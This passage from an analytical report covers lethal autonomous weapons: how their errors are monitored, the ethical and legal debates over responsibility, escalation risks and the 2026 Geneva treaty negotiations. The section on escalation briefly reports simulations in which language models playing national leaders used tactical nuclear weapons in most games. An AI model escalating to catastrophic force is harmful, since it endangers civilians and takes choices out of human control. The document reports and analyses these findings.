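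Monitoring works only if someone finds out about the mistakes. If the true rate of wrong engagements has risen to 1% and investigators discover one in five of them, there is a 37% chance that they will find none in 500 engagements. Mistakes are even harder to discover when drones attack without a communications link.

The Pentagon has had trouble staffing its oversight of AI in general. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included target recognition, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report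 shows* (Eisner, 2026). Three of the ten respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026).

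## The ethical arguments and the question of responsibility

Even a well-tested autonomous weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for about 20 years over whether an army may use such a weapon anyway, and who should be held responsible for the death.

### Machines without fear or anger

The best-known argument in favour comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. It runs roughly as follows:

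1. The right standard for a weapon is how soldiers actually behave, which often falls short of the law.
2. Many of their violations come from fear, anger, revenge or stress.
3. Engineers can build machines without these emotions. A machine also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
4. With better sensors as well, such machines could break the law of war less often than soldiers do, and armies should develop them.

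Arkin bases his account of how human troops behave on a 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

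These answers are disturbing, but they do not give a rate of unlawful killing. The 10% are people who had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked someone, so nobody can compare that figure with a recogniser's false positive rate to judge which is worse.

How accurate a machine must be for the argument to hold depends on why soldiers shoot civilians. Suppose soldiers meet 1,000 civilians in doubtful situations and shoot ten, six out of fear or anger and four because they mistake them for fighters. A machine without emotions would not shoot the first six. It could misidentify people twice as often as the soldiers do, shoot eight, and still be an improvement. If it misidentifies 30, as it easily might in an unfamiliar landscape, it shoots three times as many as the soldiers did. The fourth step of the argument is therefore a forecast, since Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants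 among the "daunting problems remaining".

Emotions also only partly explain atrocities. Arkin lists other reasons why armies kill civilians, including genocide, collective punishment and military usefulness, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But leaders often set these aims as policy, and a machine can carry out their orders without sharing their motives, whereas a soldier might refuse. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council whether robots could tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. *Crimes of dispassion* adds that systematic killing erodes moral restraint in the people who use the weapons. The Israeli officers' testimony about Lavender fits this worry, since they mostly described routine rather than rage.

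Whether the machine does better than a human also depends on which human it is compared with. It is easier to outperform a frightened soldier at a checkpoint than a remote operator who, like the machine, is in no danger. For an army deciding what to use, the most relevant comparison is with a person advised by the same software, because any program good enough to recognise civilians could warn a soldier about them. That option is unavailable when jamming cuts the link between the person and the weapon.

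Heyns (2017) argues that it would not be enough for autonomous weapons to match the average soldier. The law holds medical specialists to a higher standard than general practitioners, and airlines to a higher standard than car drivers. Soldiers who make mistakes also benefit from the sympathy of the comrades who usually judge them, and Heyns sees no reason to extend that leniency to machines.

### Sparing one's own soldiers

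A second argument in favour is that a state owes it to its troops not to expose them to lethal danger if a safer method would achieve the same lawful aim. Autonomous weapons are safer for the troops, so the state should use them where they work equally well. The philosopher Bradley Strawser made this argument in 2010 for remotely piloted drones, which already keep the pilot out of the aircraft. Autonomy adds less protection than remote piloting did, though it adds some in Ukraine, where both armies hunt drone pilots.

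The main difficulty is that making soldiers safer may put civilians on the other side at greater risk. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons only if those civilians face less risk than an all-human army would impose on them, and the risk is as low as is technically feasible.

To explain why the distribution of risk matters as well as the total, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. A government can choose among three policies:

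| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the others. Protecting half completely is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think a sufficiently accurate autonomous weapon resembles this last policy, because the attacker's soldiers face no danger and the enemy's civilians face less than before.

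This holds only if all civilians benefit, and recognisers' errors do not fall evenly on them. Imagine a million civilians who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by a human army. An autonomous weapon halves the risk for 990,000 of them, but it often mistakes pickups for rocket carriers, so the 10,000 people who drive pickups now have a 1 in 100 chance of being killed. Expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 595, but the drivers' risk rises tenfold, which puts them in the position of the unlucky million in the table. Simpson and Müller's own principle requires precautions for each person's safety, so the army would have to fix the error or keep the weapon away from roads with pickups.

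### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
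2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the buyer of the system's limits or if it has since learned behaviour that they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot, because the order influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires the ability to suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to send such a machine to war.

Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who can act independently but is too young to bear the blame.

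Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than many people who use it assume. The aircraft in his example has reasons of its own and revises its beliefs from experience. He accepts that the weapons in use when he wrote were like long-range artillery, for which the officer who orders the fire is responsible even when a shell lands in the wrong place. A recogniser that labels a tractor as a tank has no reasons of its own for killing the driver. Sparrow's remarks on landmines fit today's drones better. He writes that part of what is wrong with mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed.

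Simpson and Müller criticise the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children and armed them, and hardly anyone doubts that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent. On this view, the less a commander can predict what a machine will do, the stronger the case for blaming the commander who launched it.

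Simpson and Müller concede that a smaller gap in responsibility remains. A bridge may collapse in a flood so rare that engineers had no duty to design for it, and then nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, if regulators set a proper standard of reliability, engineers meet it and commanders respect the weapon's limits, some civilians will still die without anyone being at fault. Someone may still owe compensation, as the maker of a useful drug might for a rare side effect. But this excuse applies only where a proper standard exists. Simpson and Müller would normally blame public authorities that failed to regulate, and neither the American nor the British government has published a maximum error rate.

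Other writers try to fill the gap by assigning responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, distributes it across the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting blame in advance for whatever the machine does. That would give one powerful person a good reason to be careful, but it would also mean punishing that person for something nobody could have foreseen, which is the unfairness that worried Sparrow. Heyns identifies the opposite problem with spreading the blame, which is that nobody is effectively responsible if everyone is.

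### Killing without understanding

The arguments so far would lose much of their force if the weapons became accurate enough and someone always answered for them. The philosopher Peter Asaro and Heyns object on grounds that no improvement could remove. Heyns presents Asaro's argument in these steps:

1. The law of war permits people to use lethal force only after a deliberate human decision.
2. Nobody can delegate a power that they do not have, and no one has the power to kill without applying their mind.
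3. A machine cannot apply its mind, because it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to take one.
4. A killing that a machine decides on is therefore arbitrary, even if the victim is an enemy soldier and the aim is perfect.

Heyns adds that such a killing violates the victim's dignity because it treats a person as an object to destroy and removes even the faint hope of appealing to the attacker's humanity. He compares it to a mandatory death sentence, where legislators condemn everyone who meets certain criteria and no judge considers the individual. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms "reduce people to data points". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Asaro's conclusion that "we must prohibit the use of such systems".

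Sparrow (2016) argued in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, because a gunner who shells a wood does not consider the individual soldiers in it either. Heyns's position makes the distinction harder to draw, because he requires human deliberation somewhere in the process but not before every shot. A commander who chooses where and when an autonomous weapon operates, and what type of target it attacks, has surely done some deliberating.

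Still, the gunner decides to attack these soldiers now, while the user of a searching weapon approves a description that will apply later to whoever fits it. That makes the weapon more like a mine than a shell. Defenders of such weapons are right that mines raise the same worry, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Heyns believes this worry was among the reasons.

Heyns wrote in 2013 that if machine killing is inherently wrong, no level of technical competence can justify it. That principle would rule out an autonomous weapon even if it would kill 50 civilians in a campaign where a human force would kill 100. Refusing to use the weapon would then mean 50 more civilian deaths, and the people at risk might prefer surviving to being killed after proper human consideration. Sharkey (2018) advises opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous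 and other weapons compromise it too. The dignity argument also has little bearing on a gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

### Judgements that rules cannot capture

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser also wanted an objection that would outlast technical progress. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains their complaint that existing objections were contingent. One of their arguments is that computers cannot make moral judgements, because computers can only follow rules and moral judgement cannot be written down as a list of rules. Proportionality is the obvious example, since lawyers explain it with phrases such as "good faith" and "reasonable military commander".

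The argument that machines can never weigh civilian harm as experienced officers do works best against older weapons, which follow hand-written rules. A trained network could in principle learn to do so from examples, but engineers would need thousands of past attacks that officers had labelled as excessive or acceptable. Officers disagree about such cases, armies keep many of them secret, and the right label changes with the state of the battle. A network that learned the labels perfectly would also learn the officers' biases. The argument therefore does not prove that such a machine is impossible, but it does identify a serious obstacle to building one.

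Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons, much like a soldier who shoots only lawful targets but does so out of racial hatred. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) counters that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, so a weapon that cannot do so may be preferable to them. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the argument. For present-day weapons, the natural place to look for reasons is the person who launched them, as with any missile. And if an army had to choose between two forces, how many civilians each would kill seems to matter more than how pure its motives are.

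### A lawful order, a tested weapon and a dead civilian

Suppose an army has tested a loitering munition and found that it wrongly attacks one in 1,000 of the harmless vehicles it examines. Military lawyers have approved it for use against tanks. A commander checks some farmland near the front, sees no sign of civilians, and orders an operator to launch one munition, which will search four square kilometres for ten minutes. It dives on a tractor with a raised loader and kills the farmer, even though everyone involved followed orders, carried out the required checks and reported the tests honestly.

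The operator launched the weapon that killed a civilian, but the war crime of attacking civilians requires a guilty state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must generally mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and the operator meant to destroy a tank. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard in its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, could be enough. If the munition examined five harmless vehicles, the risk of a wrong attack was about 0.5%, and few judges would call taking that risk in a war reckless.

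The same reasoning protects the commander. But a charge based on recklessness would be plausible if the commander had read that the munition mistook a third of tractors for tanks in trials, and had launched it over farmland at harvest time. It might still fail at the International Criminal Court, whose standard is closer to certainty.

An army that makes 1,000 launches like this one, each with a 0.5% risk of attacking a harmless vehicle, can be more than 99% sure in advance that it will attack at least one, but it doesn't know which launch will go wrong. Criminal law developed around particular attacks, and it is unclear whether near-certainty about the whole series would count as knowledge for any one launch.

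Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. "Should have known" is a lower bar than intent. But command responsibility presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. According to Reason's *Killer Robots*, the law professor Peter Margulies would apply the doctrine to autonomous weapons anyway. Even then, a prosecutor would need to show that the commander ignored some warning, such as an earlier strike on a tractor. National military codes often punish negligence too, but no one was negligent in this case.

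The **developer's** engineers had no criminal intent either, which leaves a civil suit over a defective product. Heyns's 2013 report pointed out that many people build such a weapon, that few may understand how all its parts interact, and that victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do it. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of people killed sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the claims arose from combat.

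That leaves the **state**, which is responsible for what its armed forces do whether or not any individual is guilty. Duncan Hollis, another law professor whom Reason cites, argues that states could answer for autonomous weapons as they do for soldiers. International law requires compensation for violations, but if the army took every feasible precaution and the mistake was reasonable, there may have been no violation. The farmer's family could then have no legal claim against anyone, though they might still receive a voluntary payment. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims of Flight 655 without accepting legal liability, and some states with forces in Afghanistan paid for civilian deaths where nobody had found a violation. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons regardless of fault.

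If a human gunner had made the same reasonable mistake, nobody would be guilty either. The gap in criminal law already exists without autonomy, but autonomy probably widens it because more of the decisions that lead to a death involve no person's state of mind. Investigators can question a gunner and judge whether the account is honest. A machine could leave a more reliable record than human memory, and Heyns suggested making recording devices and a review of every lethal use a condition of deployment, but a munition that loses its link and then explodes may leave no record.

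### Whether safer wars mean more wars

Heyns argued in his report that governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers die, and that weapons which remove this risk could make force more common. Supporters often compare machines with ground troops, but if the public would never have accepted a ground invasion, the real alternative may be not to attack. This undermines Simpson and Müller's comparison of the danger to civilians with the danger under a human attack, because the human attack would never have happened. Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of operations. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each operation but governments carry out three times as many operations, 50% more civilians die.

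The evidence comes mainly from remotely piloted drones, and it is mixed. In war games that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with military officers, players retaliated less forcefully for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike that he had heard might kill 150 people, saying it would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may thus make confrontations easier both to start and to stop. Neither finding covers a war in which machines are killing people on the other side. Heyns warned that an enemy with no soldiers within reach might attack the user's civilians instead.

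### Escalation at machine speed

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists escalation and failures that cascade "at machine speed" among the strategic and military objections. A simple model shows how escalation can depend on both sides' software. Suppose each side's software answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it has just received. After ten responses at five seconds each, the force has grown about sixfold in less than a minute. If the factor is 0.8, the force shrinks to about a tenth in the same time. Each army can test its own software, but the factor also depends on the enemy's, which is secret.

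In 2020, RAND, an American research institute, published a war game about a crisis in Asia in which several sides used autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the human players had not intended. The game shows that this can happen, though one game cannot show how likely it is.

Later studies replaced the players with language models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and reported in February 2026 that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This result is hard to apply to targeting, because the models were deciding on national strategy and no human teams played the same games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to both language models and 214 national-security experts, and found broad agreement overall but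 significant differences in particular choices. None of these experiments tested the software that controls a drone or a missile battery, so the argument that such systems could escalate a conflict with each other rests mostly on reasoning.

### Spread to other armies and armed groups

Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one country could field weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a strong incentive to follow. Events have supported him so far. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's methods under pressure from jamming, and Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

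Armed groups could acquire autonomous weapons more easily than most other advanced weapons. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and the Houthis have attacked warships with drones. These cases show that armed groups adopt drones quickly, but not that any of them has used one that selects its own targets. Price is unlikely to stop them, given how cheap the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones were. A group that does not mind whom it kills would probably accept poor accuracy, and would skip the tests and legal reviews that delay a careful army.

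### Use against a state's own people

Governments could also use these weapons against demonstrators. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows deadly force only as a last resort to protect life, and Heyns doubted that a machine could apply that standard. Human Rights Watch adds that developers' biases, including in their choice of training data, could make a system more likely to target some groups than others.

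In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Two years earlier, Chinese troops had fired on civilians in Beijing. Soldiers' consciences are therefore an unreliable protection, but they have sometimes been decisive. A government that sends 10,000 soldiers against a crowd needs most of them to obey, whereas one that sends 10,000 autonomous drones might need only a few hundred technicians to obey.

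## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons concern armed conflict, so any rules they produce would do little to protect demonstrators. States have held the talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 a group of experts from these states agreed on what a set of rules might contain. In November a conference of all the parties to the convention left open whether such rules would be binding.

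### How one state can block the rest

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. It has five so far, including protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that accept it. As ABC News reports, the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

That is a demanding rule even among states that mostly agree. If each of the 128 had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it is

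$$0.99^{128} \approx 28\%$$

Real governments watch each other and trade concessions, so the figure is only an illustration. A state content with the present situation can also wait, since the others have to persuade it.

The consensus rule helps keep the United States, Russia, China and India in the CCW, because nobody can outvote them there. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies had used it widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined.

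### From informal meetings to a draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that states held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that has met every year since. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to such weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles did not define the weapons.

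Most states wanted the next Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years, to start work on a treaty. The conference took place from 13 to 17 December 2021 (GGE on LAWS, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). Russia, the United States and others opposed a treaty mandate, and the conference agreed only that the experts would meet for ten more days in 2022.

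In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final phrase lets states draft rules together while disagreeing about whether the rules should be law. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. For 2026, the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists four versions, dated 18 December 2025, 5 June, 7 July and 3 September.

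### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a meeting four days later, records in den Bosch's description of the elements in five parts: a definition, existing law and its prohibitions, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures over a weapon's life cycle, and accountability. Neither the report nor the elements are binding.

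Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. A comparison with the December draft from the GGE on LAWS shows what Austria meant.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers a weapon even if someone can use it without killing | Covers a weapon capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |
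| Making and trading | States "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Deleted on 3 September |
| Targets | Use restricted to "military objects" | The restriction to objects military by nature was gone by July |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the law |
| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person | Among the subjects France listed as missing |
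| Modified weapons | A new review after changes with a significant impact | No consensus on when or how to review |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States ensure that its capabilities and limits "are understood" | Its use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |

**The prohibitions** mostly restate existing law. The December draft banned attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It also banned the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The July draft kept this last prohibition, which the ICRC called essential. It probably matters most for trained software, because an army that does not know how often its recogniser mislabels buses in snow cannot anticipate which vehicles the weapon will hit.

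The deleted paragraph on making and trading weapons would have extended the rules from use to production. In den Bosch said in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, that he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the subject for later. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and the danger that weapons end up with someone other than the buyer.

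**Human judgement and control** was the most contested part. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the United States objected in 2025 to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It argued that the law of war contains no such requirement, that states understand the terms differently, and that combining them in one standard leaves even more room for interpretation. After the adoption, delegates from several states spoke of "control and human judgment", and the American delegate praised the paragraphs that explain the two concepts and how they relate.

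That word order makes only the judgement expressly human. France still took the report to confirm that people exercise control, and Italy added that they may do so "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could mean limits that a commander sets before launch. Turkey stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

Delegates also differed on how much practical guidance remained in the report. Italy said the report contains measures that put the concepts into effect, while Panama regretted that it lacked ethical considerations and guidance on applying the concepts in practice.

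**The life-cycle measures** changed back and forth. The December draft did not mention predictability or traceability. Observers complained about this in January (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*), and by July the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September, in den Bosch told delegates that some of them did not accept these as agreed legal terms, so he had added explanations of what each required. He also changed "understood" to "can be understood" because, he said, nobody can ensure understanding. He is right, but the change lowers the standard, because a state could meet the new wording by issuing a good manual even if the operator had not read it.

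The text still covers accountability, but in less detail. Under the December draft, states were to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. By 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had cut the corresponding paragraph to its "essence" so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. France later said that work remained on how to implement accountability in practice.

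Human Rights Watch had urged states that week to adopt the draft unchanged or strengthen it, warning that anything less would undo years of progress. That seems too harsh a judgement for the result, since states that had disagreed for a decade about what an autonomous weapon is now share one definition, although they interpret it differently.

### What "results in loss of life" does to the definition

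A narrow reading of "lethal autonomous weapon" could exclude a great deal. If a loitering munition destroys an unstaffed radar and kills nobody, its owner might argue that it was not a lethal autonomous weapon on that occasion.

In den Bosch tried to rule out this reading. Hours before the adoption, he recorded his understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, as a United Nations transcript shows. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On his reading, the munition meets the definition because it could have killed someone, whatever it hit. Any warhead that can wreck a truck can kill the driver, so the phrase would exclude little beyond jammers, nets and weapons that can only injure. The December draft, by contrast, said that using a weapon merely to injure did not exclude it from the definition.

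His statement is useful evidence of what the group meant, but it is not part of the definition. A state that prefers the narrow reading can point to the plain words "results in".

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attack's planners have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition still applies to a weapon that chooses objects from a class, such as any tank. This reading brings the Geneva text close to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons and raises the same difficulty if the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

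In EJIL: Talk!, Sari sees a different problem in the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", which would have left out a weather station that helps a missile battery without being necessary to it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. Under the adopted wording, the weapon could be a different combination of parts for each attack. Sari adds that sensors and programs might then need legal review merely because they can contribute, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

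### Whether existing law is enough

Nearly every state in the talks accepts that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether it needs additions.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It supports human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States wants the experts to spell out how existing rules apply and which measures help states follow them. It asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It also pointed out that states belong to different treaties, so a text that presents one treaty's rule as universal would be legally wrong.

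India called the elements a balanced foundation but asked for more time to deliberate. It does not want rules that stigmatise a technology or impede research, and it noted that states face different security situations. Israel has long argued that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a new treaty. China said it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate acceptable to all, which commits it to very little. It has called only a narrow class of weapons unacceptable, so a treaty on its terms might ban almost nothing that armies plan to buy.

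The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the September result and kept the consensus behind it, but it did not ask for a treaty.

The states that want a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each government. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and said that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Panama proposed cutting the discussions to five days a year if states only wanted to repeat the old ones. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that also contains political commitments.

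The American argument has some merit, because a new phrase that every state interprets differently adds little clarity. But the old phrases have the same problem. Lawyers already disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and repeating the proportionality rule does not settle that. A limit on target types or search time would be easier to apply than either the new phrase or the old ones.

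### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law by limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and by banning autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed text for the ban covers any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines.

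The ban would cover autonomous weapons that are triggered by detecting people. A drone that searches for soldiers would be unlawful, but one that searches for tanks would remain lawful even though it kills their crews.

The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons have difficulty recognising surrender and injury, and that they could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. A treaty among states would not bind criminals, but it could lead manufacturers to make and sell fewer of these weapons.

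Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, also wants negotiations on binding rules, and it criticised the November result for delaying a ban on anti-personnel systems. A military objection to the ban is that infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, so an autonomous drone that cannot attack them gives the enemy an easy way to stay safe. This is a real drawback, but the user could still send a drone flown by an operator after them, unless jamming prevented it.

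### The last night of the Review Conference

In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for this part of the conference, suggested a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

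The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers speak. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan that week, but by Thursday evening other delegations had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

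Løvold, whose publisher Lex International campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording weakened from Friday afternoon onwards:

1. States would negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
2. This became an ordinary protocol.
3. Next came an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol.
4. The presumption disappeared.
5. At about two in the morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
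6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will not decide whether to make the instrument a binding protocol until they have drafted it.

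The choice of verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests, since in 2009 the General Assembly called a conference to "elaborate a legally binding instrument" on the arms trade, and a treaty followed. The Geneva mandate lacks the words "legally binding", but it goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, but Russia or the United States can still stop the result from becoming law in 2028.

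### Counting supporters

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided.

| Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The last row comes from the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Russia and the United States were among the six countries that opposed it. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another resolution.

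The 160 votes were not votes for a treaty, since Stop Killer Robots (2025) described the 2025 resolution as "a modest approach" that supported the Geneva talks without prejudging their outcome. A better measure of support for a treaty is how many states have said they want binding rules or are ready to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had, 66 of them parties to the CCW. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes that figure as including states merely open to negotiating one. The counts are not strictly comparable, but support is clearly growing.

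### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. After the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines fell short of a ban, Canada invited willing states to a separate process, which produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty in little more than a year. Supporters could also go to the UN General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the arms trade treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week.

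Either route would remove the veto, but neither could compel states to join. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the mine ban.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the military powers carry out 90% of the attacks that a strong treaty would forbid. A weak treaty that everyone joins would prevent 20% of all such attacks, and has a probability $r$ of ever being adopted. A strong treaty without the powers would prevent the other states' 10%, and would also reduce the powers' attacks by a share $s$ through stigma and pressure from allies. The strong treaty prevents more when

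$$0.1 + 0.9s > 0.2r$$

The strong treaty has to reduce the powers' attacks by more than 11% to be the better choice if the weak treaty is certain, but any reduction is enough if the weak treaty has only an even chance of being agreed. The figures are invented, but they show that the case for staying in Geneva depends heavily on whether Russia and the United States would ever accept binding rules, and the events of November gave little reason to think they would.

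The landmine treaty offers mixed evidence on whether stigma restrains states. The United States restricted its own use of anti-personnel mines for long periods without joining, yet it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid them there on a vast scale. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up than mines, since armies expect them to become more useful. A state that felt threatened might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons just as quickly.

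South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because competing forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also oppose splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty would not necessarily end the CCW talks in Geneva. The CCW's rules on mines still bind some states that never joined the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

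### How anyone could check compliance

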